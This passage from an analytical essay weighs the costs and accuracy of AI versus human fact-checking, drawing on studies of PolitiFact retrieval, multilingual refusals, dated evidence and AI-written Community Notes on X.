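Across the industry, 62% of organisations reported a larger audience in 2025 and 13.9% reported a smaller one. Audiences can grow on video apps while visits to websites fall, so these figures do not rule out the effect Holan describes. But grants and Meta's fees, the two largest sources of income, do not depend directly on website visits. On present evidence, AI summaries have done less financial damage than decisions by Meta, Google and the American government.

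There is even less evidence that models have replaced fact-checkers. Just over half of the organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey had made AI tools part of their work, but the share expecting AI to take the lead within three years fell from 12.9% to 5.8%. AI has also added to fact-checkers' work. Full Fact suspected that AI was involved in the material behind four of the fact-checks it published in November 2024 and at least 27 of those from October 2025.

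AI is also changing what funders will pay for. Full Fact has won £400,000 from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation to build a test of how accurate and reliable language models are. Peter Erdelyi, a media executive who spoke at the same conference as Holan, advised fact-checkers to look for business customers, for example by monitoring misinformation for insurers or training clinic staff. Only two or three of the 20 organisations he had studied relied on donations alone. Selling to businesses would ease the public-good problem, but it would move skilled people away from claims that matter mostly to the public.

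### The price of a machine check

Huang and colleagues estimated what it costs to have an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search, check false or misleading articles written by AI. A check cost 17.9 cents on average, with 6.4 cents for the model and 11.5 cents (64%) for searches. Each search cost 2.5 cents, and the agent ran four or five per article. The estimates are based on list prices and the length of the agent's transcripts, so an actual bill might differ.

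Searches make up most of the price of a check, so cheaper models would lower it only a little. If the model were free, a check would still cost 11.5 cents. A company with its own search engine could presumably run checks for less.

An $800 fact-check costs about 4,500 times as much as the agent's $0.18 check. If the agent made 10 more errors per 100 claims than a person, the break-even cost per error would be ($800 − $0.18) ÷ 0.10, or about $8,000, compared with about $8 in the Zefr study. If the agent made only one more error per 100 claims, the break-even would be about $80,000.

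A wrong fact-check can do $8,000 of harm if enough people read it. Full Fact's most popular article of 2025 had 104,450 readers, so an error that cost each of them less than 8 cents on average would add up to that much. Its typical article has far fewer readers, about 4,700 if the website's visitors are divided by the year's publications, and an error would have to cost each of them $1.70. The case for paying a person is therefore strongest for claims that many people will look up.

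### What the 18 cents leaves out

The ratio of 4,500 overstates the saving because a machine check and a published fact-check are different products. The agent could search the public web but could not call anyone. In Huang and colleagues' results, the articles that looked hardest to verify had more claims for which the agent found too little evidence. An hour spent phoning experts about these claims costs about $40 at Full Fact's average pay, as much as 220 machine checks. A system that passed even a few claims to a person would therefore cost far more than 18 cents per claim.

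Nobody signs the agent's verdict or has to correct it. An organisation that publishes fact-checks has to prepare for lawsuits, which costs money even in years when nobody sues. Full Fact spent only £6,160 on legal and professional fees in 2024, but it aims to hold at least four months' running costs in reserve, about £1.15 million, partly in case of legal proceedings. A publisher that used the agent would need the same protection, and probably more if it published more verdicts.

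Part of the price of a human fact-check pays for work after publication. Full Fact asks people who repeat false claims to correct them, and obtained 74 corrections and clarifications in 2025. After it investigated a claim that the UK had the world's 12th largest "female health gap", the libraries of both houses of Parliament, the Scottish government and two leading medical journals made corrections. A model could draft the requests, but an editor is more likely to act on a request from an organisation with a reputation to lose.

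Besides price, a model's one clear advantage over human fact-checkers is speed. PolitiFact checked 54 items for Facebook in January 2020, but only nine within a day of their posting and 23 within a week. Most of the people who will see a false post may have seen it before the check is published.

### Checking costs more than generating

Huang and colleagues also recorded the cost of generating each false article. It averaged 1.45 cents, so checking cost 12.4 times as much as generating. Seven models wrote the articles, and the ratio ranged from 3.6 for the most expensive model to 169 for the cheapest.

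Most of that range comes from the price of writing. Writing an article cost 0.13 cents with the cheapest model and 4.34 cents with the most expensive, a 33-fold difference, while the cost of checking varied only from about 15 to 22 cents. The averages also leave out the cost of failed attempts and refusals, so a usable article costs somewhat more to generate than these figures suggest.

The gap is much wider when people do the checking. For the price of one $800 fact-check, someone could generate about 55,000 false articles. Most of them would find no readers, though, so they would not need checking. Finding an audience also takes money or time, for example for accounts and advertising, which the study did not measure. The relevant comparison is between the cost of getting a false claim to many people and the cost of checking it once.

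One fact-check can also address many copies of the same claim. During the 2024 British election campaign, Full Fact's software found 674 repeats of claims and helped the organisation publish 217 verdicts. False articles that repeat an old claim are therefore much cheaper to deal with than those that make a new one.

### Choosing what to check

Nobody can check everything, so fact-checkers have to decide which claims are worth the money. A check is worth paying for when:

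Chance the claim is false × harm the check would prevent > cost of the check

Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being false, and a check would prevent $1,000 of harm if it is. The expected benefit is $300, which justifies an 18-cent machine check but not an $800 human one. If the machine check raises the estimated chance that the claim is false to 90%, the expected benefit of a human check rises to $900, more than its cost. A cheap machine check can therefore help decide which claims people should check, even if nobody would publish its verdict.

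The cost of a system that checks claims by machine and passes some to people depends almost entirely on how many it passes on. Suppose someone generates 1,000 false articles for $14.50. Checking them all by machine costs about $179. If the machine passes 5% to people, checking those 50 articles at $800 each costs $40,000. Halving the price of a machine check would save about $89, while halving the share passed to people would save $20,000.

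Fact-checkers give priority to claims that look specific, harmful and well sourced. Huang and colleagues warn that false articles can exploit this. A model can write articles with all of these features, and some cite real institutions for claims that nobody can settle without an expert or unpublished data. An organisation that always checks the most alarming claim first could spend its whole week on a few of these.

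Fact-checkers can rank claims by how much harm a check would prevent per day of work. Spending ten days on one check that would prevent $5,000 of harm is a worse choice than spending them on five two-day checks that would prevent $1,500 each. Fact-checkers have to estimate the time in advance, which is easier for those who have investigated similar claims.

Another defence is to check a claim only after it has reached a certain number of people. This is hard to game cheaply, because an author can generate a thousand articles for a few dollars but still has to find readers for each one. But waiting further delays fact-checks that are already slow, and only the platforms know how far a post has spread. *Facebook told Full Fact to remove fact-check ratings on doctored video* (Tobitt, 2020) reported that Full Fact asked Facebook in 2020 to show how often users had shared the items in its queue.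 Fact-checkers who are no longer in Meta's programme do not get the queue at all.

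## How well models fact-check without earlier human fact-checks

An AI agent that checks a claim for 18 cents searches a web that already contains fact-checks people were paid to write. Whether it can replace those people depends on how well it checks claims that nobody has checked yet.

### Substitutes and complements

Two goods are *substitutes* if a fall in the price of one makes people buy less of the other, as with butter and margarine. They are *complements* if it makes people buy more of the other, as with printers and ink. The same words can describe usefulness instead of sales. A model and a fact-check are complements in this sense if:

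Benefit of the fact-check when people have the model > benefit of the fact-check when they don't

If the benefit is smaller when people have the model, the two are substitutes.

Suppose 5,000 people read a fact-check, and 40% of them would otherwise have got the claim wrong. The fact-check corrects 2,000 people. Once a model is available, 20,000 people ask it about the claim and only 2,000 still read the fact-check. If the model is right 60% of the time unaided and 90% of the time when it finds the fact-check, the fact-check now corrects 800 people directly and 6,000 through the model, so the model and the fact-check are complements. If the model is already right 90% of the time without the fact-check, the fact-check corrects only the 800 people who read it directly, so the two are substitutes.

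In both cases the publisher has lost 3,000 of its 5,000 readers. A fact-check can therefore become more useful to the public while earning less for its publisher.

### PolitiFact's claims with PolitiFact's answers

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on how much models gain from human fact-checks. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, they tested 15 models against PolitiFact's ratings. They gave each model a claim and the name of whoever made it, and asked it to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", or answer that it did not have enough information. The main results cover 6,137 claims.

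The researchers then repeated the test with retrieval from PolitiFact's own work:

1. They downloaded PolitiFact's archive from 2007 to October 2024.
2. They gave GPT-3.5 each article and its verdict, asked for a one-paragraph summary, and added the verdict to the end of the summary. This produced 24,451 summaries.
3. A small language model turned each summary into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers.
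4. For each test claim, software found the three, six or nine summaries with the closest match.
5. The model under test received the claim and these summaries, and chose a rating.

With six summaries, the set included the article about that exact claim 98% of the time.

The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, with rare ratings counting as much as common ones.

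| Model | Extra ability | Unaided | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | – | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini Search | Web search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o Search | Web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Unaided, the standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32. GPT-4o matched PolitiFact on 27% of claims, while always answering "false" would have matched it on 31%. Reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering, helped a little or not at all. Web search helped the GPT models a good deal but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 0.32 to 0.27. The Gemini models almost never cited a page, so they may have made little use of the search results.

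Choosing among PolitiFact's six ratings is harder than deciding between true and false. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 was right on nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when it had only those two options. Unaided models score low partly because it is hard to guess where PolitiFact draws the line between "half true" and "mostly false".

### Looking up the answer

Because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, a model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying its last words. A program that always did this would have been right about 98% of the time, more often than any of the models. The test therefore shows that models can use an existing fact-check, but not that they can reach a verdict from evidence.

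The scores suggest copying. GPT-4o Search with the summaries matched PolitiFact on 92% of claims, while Snopes matched it on only 70% to 75%. Even a very good checker would be unlikely to agree with PolitiFact that often if it worked independently. Most of the remaining mismatches involved the "pants on fire" rating, which PolitiFact uses for falsehoods it also finds ridiculous.

Web search also allowed models to copy human fact-checks. GPT-4o Search linked to PolitiFact's article on the exact claim in 46% of its answers, and it cited fact-checking sites more often than any other type of source. Its unaided score of 0.76 therefore partly measures how well it finds PolitiFact's articles.

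DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by their access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. That may be true, but testing it would require giving the models the documents PolitiFact's reporters used, without PolitiFact's article. Removing only the verdict from each summary would not be enough, because the rest of the summary also explains PolitiFact's conclusion.

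### Accuracy and refusals in 30 languages

Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, tested models without giving them any fact-checks to read. They gave five models 61,514 claims in 30 languages and asked whether each was true or false, allowing the answer "no verdict". GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, at 73%, but gave no verdict on 43% of claims. The accuracy figure must leave out the refusals, because a model that declined 43% of the claims could not otherwise be right on 73%. Putting the two figures together gives a different picture:

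| Model | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58% | 25% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 32% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 34% | 26% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 34% | 30% | 37% |

GPT-4o gave 16 fewer right answers per 100 claims than GPT-3.5, but also 10 fewer wrong ones. It is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 1.6 times the benefit of a right one. If people had to check every claim GPT-4o declined to judge, they would still be checking 43% of the claims.

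GPT-3.5's error rate ranged from 12.5% in Dutch and 17.1% in German to 46% in Arabic and 49.9% in Serbian, where it did no better than a coin toss. All five models were also less accurate on claims worded as facts than on claims worded as opinions, with GPT-4o scoring 65% and 79% respectively. This is a drawback for fact-checking, which deals mostly with factual statements.

GPT-4o did better on claims made after its training data ended (80%) than on earlier ones (73%), although that data could not have covered the later claims. Saju and colleagues suggest that models judge claims partly by how they sound. The later claims may also have included more false ones, which would raise the score of a model that tends to answer "false". Neither tendency would help much with a false claim that sounds dull and plausible.

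### How often models guess

A model that declines to answer can pass the claim to a person, but a model that guesses gives no warning. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. It also calculates a "hallucination rate", or guessing rate:

Guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ questions the model did not answer correctly

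Even cautious models sometimes guess instead of declining to answer. In April 2026, the model with the best rate listed by Artificial Analysis, a version of Grok 4.20, gave wrong answers to 17% of the questions it did not answer correctly and declined the rest.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first has a guessing rate of 60%, so it gives 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions. The second has a guessing rate of 5%, so it gives 2 wrong answers and declines 38. If people check everything the models decline, the second model needs 22 more human checks and makes 22 fewer errors. That is one extra check per error avoided, so at $800 a check, the lower guessing rate saves money only if an error costs more than $800.

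A low guessing rate doesn't mean that a model can answer many questions correctly, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed in September 2026 was 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

Models also answer more of the test's questions correctly than they used to. When the test was new, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. The highest accuracy rose from 57% in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, to 67% in September. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so later scores can't be compared with these.

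Models that have documents to read can still guess when the right one is missing. In the PolitiFact test, retrieval failed to find the matching article for about 3% of claims. Models were poor at recognising these cases and often rated the claims anyway. The same problem would arise with every claim that nobody has checked, because there would be no matching article to find.

### Claims too new for a fact-check

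A model tested on old claims can have information that no fact-checker had at the time. In April 2020 Facebook was removing posts that said COVID-19 was made in a laboratory, and in May 2021 it began to allow them again. A model asked about this claim today may use information published after April 2020.

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested how much a model's accuracy depends on when its evidence appeared. They took 2,513 real claims, removed any evidence from fact-checking sites, and worked out when the remaining pages appeared. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, judged 75.3% of the claims correctly with no evidence, 78.2% with evidence dated no later than the claim, and 84.4% with later and undated pages added.

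For 54% of the claims, the researchers found no evidence that they could date to before the claim. Access to all the pages raised accuracy on these claims from 74.6% to 83.5%. For claims with some earlier evidence, it rose only from 82.4% to 85.5%. Many pages had no recoverable date, so the share of claims without earlier evidence is probably below 54%. In a second set, made up of numerical claims, almost all the evidence was older than the claim, and later pages made no difference. Figures that are already public can be used to check a claim about unemployment, but not one about an explosion that happened this morning.

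Even the 75.3% overstates how well the model would do on new claims, because it had learned about some of the events in training. When the researchers replaced names and dates with placeholders in a similar test, the share of true claims it classified as true fell from 42% to 13%. An older model, trained before the events, showed no such fall.

Newer models do fairly well once the first reports are out. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LiveFact*, had a model write 4,392 claims about news events from November 2025, and people checked the labels. GPT-5.1 correctly sorted 79% of the claims into real, fake or ambiguous using pages published up to the day of the event, and 81% with three more days of coverage. The evidence was limited to page titles, sources and dates, which probably lowered the scores.

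When the evidence was pages from at least three days before the event, the right answer was "ambiguous" for 84% of the claims. GPT-5.2 gave the right answer 81% of the time, GPT-5.1 68%, and Llama 3.3 70B 24%. Llama scored low because it kept giving verdicts that the evidence could not support.

Commercial chatbots can also find facts that are only hours old. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC reports in six languages, mostly less than a day after publication. BBC journalists had therefore already established the answers. Four of the six chatbots answered more than 90% correctly. But when the researchers put a false detail in the question, models that had scored 88% to 96% fell to between 19% and 70%. This second test is closer to fact-checking, because a fact-checker has to notice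 false details. All the models did worst in Hindi, and failures to find the right source caused more than 70% of all errors.

*CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested models on claims from 2025 that volunteers on X had already written notes about. Web search raised the macro F1 of Grok 4.3, a model from xAI, from 0.54 to 0.84. Reasoning without search raised it only to 0.72, and made some other models worse. Giving the models the links that the volunteers had cited, in addition to search, added two points for Grok, one and a half for GPT-5-nano and nothing for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a model that can search well gains little from a list of sources. But the notes and other people's fact-checks were already online when the models searched, so the models could have found them.

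The cleanest way to keep existing verdicts out of a test is to use claims that nobody has checked. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, took 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about rumours in Japan. Three professional annotators checked each claim against up to ten web pages from a set of approved sources that excluded two fact-checking sites. All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supporting details. They were also less accurate when they had to find the relevant page themselves than when they were given the right passage.

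### The dependence argument

These results matter for an argument that cheap machine checking will eventually undermine itself. It runs as follows:

1. Models are more accurate on claims that people have already checked.
2. Cheap answers from models take readers and income away from those people.
3. With less income, they publish fewer new fact-checks.
4. With fewer new fact-checks to draw on, models become less accurate on new claims.

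Existing fact-checks clearly help models, but nobody knows by how much for the best current ones. When given existing fact-checks, GPT-4o went from matching PolitiFact on 27% of claims to 86%, but it had no web search and could copy the verdict. GPT-4o Search gained only 15 percentage points, from 77% to 92%, partly because it could already find many of the fact-checks. The 2026 tests don't compare the same model on claims with and without an existing fact-check. A fair comparison would record a model's verdicts before anyone had published a check and ask again afterwards, with similar unchecked claims as a control. If the true accuracies were 80% and 85%, the study would need about 900 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the $7.50 a claim that Niwa and colleagues paid, labelling all 1,800 would cost about $13,500.

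Evidence that models reduce fact-checkers' income is much weaker. Surveys cited by Suzgun and colleagues found that 7% of news consumers worldwide used chatbots for news every week in 2025, rising to 15% among those under 25. Some of these people presumably visit fact-checking sites less. But fact-checkers' two main sources of income, grants and Meta's fees, don't depend directly on visits. Models could still reduce this income if funders came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that human fact-checks were no longer needed.

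Fact-checkers do tend to produce less when they lose income, as Full Fact probably did after Google stopped funding it. This part of the argument holds whatever caused the loss, so decisions in Washington or at Meta could deprive models of a source of evidence even if the models never took readers from fact-checkers.

How much accuracy would then fall depends on how many of the claims that people ask about have a fact-check:

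Overall accuracy = (share with a fact-check × accuracy on those) + (share without × accuracy on those)

Suppose 30% of claims have an earlier human fact-check, and a model is right on 90% of these and 80% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 83%. If the share with a fact-check halves to 15%, accuracy falls to 81.5%. With GPT-4o's figures from the PolitiFact test, 86% with a fact-check and 27% without, the same change would lower accuracy by about 9 points. Having fewer fact-checks is therefore a serious problem for models that do badly without them and a fairly minor one for models that do well.

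Timing also limits the damage from losing new fact-checks. Few of PolitiFact's checks for Facebook appeared within a day of the post, so models mostly have to manage without one on the first day already. The loss would come in the following days and weeks, when a fact-check would normally have appeared and people are still asking about the claim. Old fact-checks would remain online and still help with old rumours, which often come back.

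A shortage of fact-checks would also make models harder to test. Both the PolitiFact study and the 30-language study used published fact-checks as the correct answers. Without new fact-checks, developers would have to pay people to check claims, as Niwa and colleagues did. At $7.50 a claim, checking 2,000 new claims a month would cost $180,000 a year, which a large AI company could afford. The price is low because the work was easier than producing a published fact-check. The annotators chose from pages that software had found and didn't write an article.

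### Primary records

One reply to the dependence argument is that models can use the same court records, statistics and official statements that fact-checkers use. Niwa and colleagues' annotators relied heavily on Japanese government sites, and the volunteers in Singh and colleagues' data often cited Congress and the US Justice Department. Where such records exist, an earlier fact-check mostly just spares the model from having to search for them.

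But for 559 of the 1,913 Japanese claims (29%), the annotators found no page that supported or contradicted the claim, though they had about nine candidate pages for each. Some of the answers may have been elsewhere on the web. Others would have required calling an official or visiting an archive, and in those cases a fact-checker adds information that no model could have found. Fact-checks that contain new evidence are therefore more likely to complement the model, while those that only collect public documents are more likely to substitute for it.

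### Paying for the source

AI companies could also pay fact-checkers for the use of their work, which would not cost much. At Facebook's old fees, all the tagged fact-checks published in a year would cost at most about $73 million, or 9 cents for each of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT every week in October 2025.

Charging for each use of a fact-check would raise less than it seems. If an AI company paid 2.5 cents each time its model used one, about the price of one web search, an article that cost $800 to produce would need 32,000 uses to cover its cost. A typical Full Fact article has about 4,700 readers, and the same number of uses would earn about $118. A yearly fee for everything an organisation publishes would suit fact-checkers better, because it would also pay for checks that few people need.

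Getting AI companies to pay at all is the harder problem. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site and has threatened legal action against AI firms. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cited the BBC and GPT-5 almost never did. Claude still answered 90% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 85%, presumably because other outlets had reported the same facts. A publisher that withholds its articles has little bargaining power if the facts are available elsewhere. A fact-checker has more when it holds evidence that nobody else has, but only until another site repeats it.

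### Better models

Some evidence suggests that better models may need less help from earlier fact-checks. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares how two versions of GPT-5.4 rated claims that PolitiFact had checked, on a scale from 0 (not misleading) to 1 (misleading). The smaller version gave true claims an average of 0.66 and false ones 0.92. The full version rated true claims much lower, at 0.37, and false ones about the same, at 0.90. However, PolitiFact had already published its verdicts, and only 67 of the claims were true.

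A fact-check can be more useful to a better model. Among the Llama models that DeVerna and colleagues tested, the largest gained 0.64 from PolitiFact's summaries and the smallest only 0.24, because the larger model was better at using them. Models that could already search gained less. A fact-check is therefore most useful to a model that reads evidence well but can't find the same evidence elsewhere. As models get better at both reading and finding evidence, fact-checks that repeat public information should lose value first. Those based on interviews, unpublished records or local knowledge should keep their value longest, and they are usually the most expensive to produce.

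## Volunteers and AI writers in Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, gets much of its fact-checking from people it doesn't pay. In Community Notes, users write short notes on posts they consider misleading, usually with a source. Other users rate the notes, and X publishes a note under the post only if people who normally disagree with one another find it helpful. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, since updated to June 2026) reports that about 40,000 people write at least one note in a typical month and 605,000 write or rate notes.

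Since September 2025, AI models have also written notes. They can't rate them, so people still decide what X publishes.

### How X decides which notes to publish

A rater can call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's main scoring model then looks for the numbers that best predict all the ratings people have given. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the formula:

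Predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The model estimates each rater's viewpoint from which other raters they have agreed with before. It is given no information about raters' politics, but the estimates closely track left and right. If raters split along these lines, the last term accounts for the split, and the split does not raise the note's helpfulness score. To be published, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass some further checks.

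Suppose the same 100 people rate two notes. Eighty lean left (viewpoint −1) and 20 lean right (viewpoint +1). For each person, the overall average plus their generosity is 0.2.

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | Total | Helpfulness score | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.30 | −0.5 |
| Note B | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 0.55 | 0 |

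With Note A's numbers, the formula predicts every rating exactly, giving 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for a left-leaning rater and 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for a right-leaning one. Note A fails despite its large majority, and it would still score 0.30 if 95 left-leaning people supported it and only five right-leaning people objected. Note B passes with fewer supporters because they come equally from both sides.

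The model also lowers the score of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that the effect is about the same as giving every note nine extra ratings that earn it no credit:

Final score = score before the adjustment × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 9)

With 100 ratings, Note B's final score is 0.55 × 100 ÷ 109 = 0.50. With 10 ratings from equally favourable people, the score would be only 0.29, and the note would need 24 ratings to reach 0.40. The adjustment stops a few early raters from getting a bad note published, but a good note can fail because too few people rated it. In November 2025, X added a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

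### An AI writer against human writers

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The system wrote no notes on 36% of the posts it received, mostly because readers were unlikely to find them misleading. It submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker compared the AI and human notes using 108,169 ratings from people who could see which notes came from AI.

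| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average helpfulness score | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Published | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rejected as not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Individual raters preferred the AI notes to human notes. Centrist and left-leaning raters rated them about 10 percentage points higher, while right-leaning raters favoured them by only about one point. Yet X published a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human notes.

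The main reason is that the AI notes arrived late. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note as soon as they saw the post. When a post had both kinds of notes, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. Early notes have more time to collect ratings, and X displays them more prominently to raters.

Having fewer ratings can keep an AI note from being published even if it is as good as a human note. Suppose both notes score 0.55 before the adjustment for few ratings. With 51 ratings, the median for human notes, the human note's final score is 0.55 × 51 ÷ 60 = 0.47, so X publishes it. With 22 ratings, the median for AI notes, the AI note's final score is 0.55 × 22 ÷ 31 = 0.39, so X doesn't. To make up for this, the AI note would need an unadjusted score about 0.09 higher than the human note needs. The AI notes had roughly that advantage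 among centrists and left-leaning raters, but not among right-leaning raters, whose support they also needed.

Li and Bakker tried to remove the effect of timing by recalculating the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small difference. Other comparisons also suggest that the 10-point figure overstates the AI's advantage. That advantage falls to 6.6 points after allowing for differences between posts. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time. In the remaining cases they preferred the AI note 54.4% of the time, only a little more often than chance.

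### X's own AI writer

By mid-2026, X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, was producing most of the published notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work for SpaceXAI, the company behind X, and run both the writer and Community Notes, so they have an interest in its success. But X publishes the ratings and scoring code, so outsiders can check many of their figures.

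In four weeks of June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones, and its notes received 22% of all ratings. Everyone else wrote 48% of published notes, and their notes received 78% of ratings. The Community Writer therefore had 3.8 times as many published notes per rating as everyone else.

Part of this efficiency comes from discarding drafts, which a volunteer who has spent an hour on a note is less likely to do. X's largest feed of possibly misleading posts contained about 683,000 posts in those four weeks. A model dropped 83% of these because it predicted they were unlikely to get a published note. The Community Writer drafted notes for about 76,800 posts and submitted notes on about 9,000. X published notes on 946, or about one for every 81 posts with drafts. After submission, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that look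 likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

The Community Writer also avoids the delay that limited Li and Bakker's system. The median post in its largest feed was about three hours old, compared with ten hours in the smallest feed, which contains only posts that several users have requested notes on. When both the Community Writer and someone else wrote a note that stayed up, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

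Among posts with a published note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. Miller and colleagues conclude that AI adds to what people do, and that people who saw an AI note on a post were content to leave it alone. That is one possible explanation for the 42%. Those posts may never have received human notes anyway, in which case the AI notes are a clear gain, or people may have written good notes if the AI hadn't written one first. X could find out by withholding AI notes from a random sample of posts and counting how many get a published human note.

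### Ratings as the scarce input

When a note takes an hour to write, the effort limits how many notes volunteers have to rate. A model removes that limit by letting anyone generate thousands of drafts, but each submitted note still takes up volunteers' time. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), an analysis by the think tank R Street Institute of notes from September 2025 to March 2026, found that volunteers gave 304 ratings for every AI note that X published and 908 for every human one.

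These ratings are free to X, but they take time. R Street Institute assumes that a rating takes a minute and a half and values the time at $15 an hour, which comes to 37.5 cents a rating:

- Published AI note: 304 × $0.375 = $114
- Published human note: 908 × $0.375 = about $340

At 30 seconds a rating, the costs would be $38 and about $114. Either way, rating costs much more than drafting. If a draft costs 18 cents, the price of an AI agent's check in Huang and colleagues' study, 81 drafts cost about $15. Halving the ratings needed for an AI note would save $57 of volunteers' time at the institute's prices, which is more than making the drafts free would save.

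The figures exaggerate the difference between AI and human notes. About 18% of human notes argue that a post is *not* misleading. X doesn't publish these notes, and AI writers can't submit them. Leaving them out would raise the share of human notes that X published from 8.9% to at most 10.8%, still well below the 18.0% for AI notes. This is consistent with Li and Bakker's result, because they compared notes on the same set of posts, while across the whole platform AI writers can choose posts where a note is likely to succeed.

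A developer who submits a weak note bears almost none of the cost of rating it, so developers left to themselves would submit too many. X limits them with a quota based on each writer's hit rate:

Hit rate = (published notes − rejected notes) ÷ all notes

The hit rate calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than 10 ratings. The quota limits how much of volunteers' attention an AI writer can use, based on its hit rate. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% may submit 500. If every note gets enough ratings to count, doubling the hit rate raises daily successes minus rejections from 5 to 100.

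Many Community Notes never get enough ratings. Laprevotte found 529,847 unpublished notes that met every condition of the main scoring model except the minimum score of 0.40. About a third would have reached it if more people had rated them as favourably as earlier raters did. Few of them were likely to get more ratings, since 69% of those at least six months old received none from established contributors after the third day.

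### Getting more from each rating

The R Street Institute suggests sending raters to notes by writers with good records. It counts 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings for a decision and estimates that X would have published about 6,193 of them with enough ratings. The estimate is probably too high because it assumes the neglected notes were as good as the ones people chose to rate. Some may have had few ratings because the posts were obscure or the notes were uninteresting. The proposal could also make it hard for new writers to build a record.

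Another way to save ratings is to keep them when a note changes. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which its Grok model drafts and then revises based on contributors' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to May in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). Revision improved the notes, but X published only 1.8% of the versions, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The typical collaborative note had five raters, compared with 12 for an AI note and 23 for a human one. Each new version starts without ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated the first version came back to rate the second. De and colleagues propose carrying ratings forward, using people who rated both versions to estimate how much the other raters' opinions would have changed.

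The 1.8% rate is low partly because it counts each version separately. There were about 1.8 versions per post, so at most about 3% of the posts got a published collaborative note. More than three-quarters of these posts had no other proposed note, so even a low success rate adds some coverage.

Laprevotte proposes changing the publication rule instead. X would publish a note once its ratings were at least as strong, on each of eight measures, as those of five notes already published. The measures include support and opposition from each side and the number of raters on each side. The note would also have to remain eligible after an additional strongly negative rating, and no rejected note could have ratings as strong.

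Laprevotte tested this rule on 857,256 past notes. Used alongside X's existing rules, it would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X published. That is 39% more notes from the same ratings, or about 28% fewer ratings per published note. For notes that both methods would publish, the new rule was typically 0.9 hours faster.

Laprevotte judged quality using ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. The additional notes received favourable ratings 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the notes X had published. If X kept rechecking the additional notes for two weeks, as it does with the notes it publishes, 22,351 would remain and 91.0% of their ratings would be favourable.

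Under the new rule, one established account trying to cheat by blocking notes would succeed with 5.6% of its targets, down from 24.4%. But five accounts working together to promote notes would succeed with 17.7% of theirs, up from 4.0%. The test used old data, so it can't show how raters would behave once X started publishing notes sooner.

### Whether "helpful" means true

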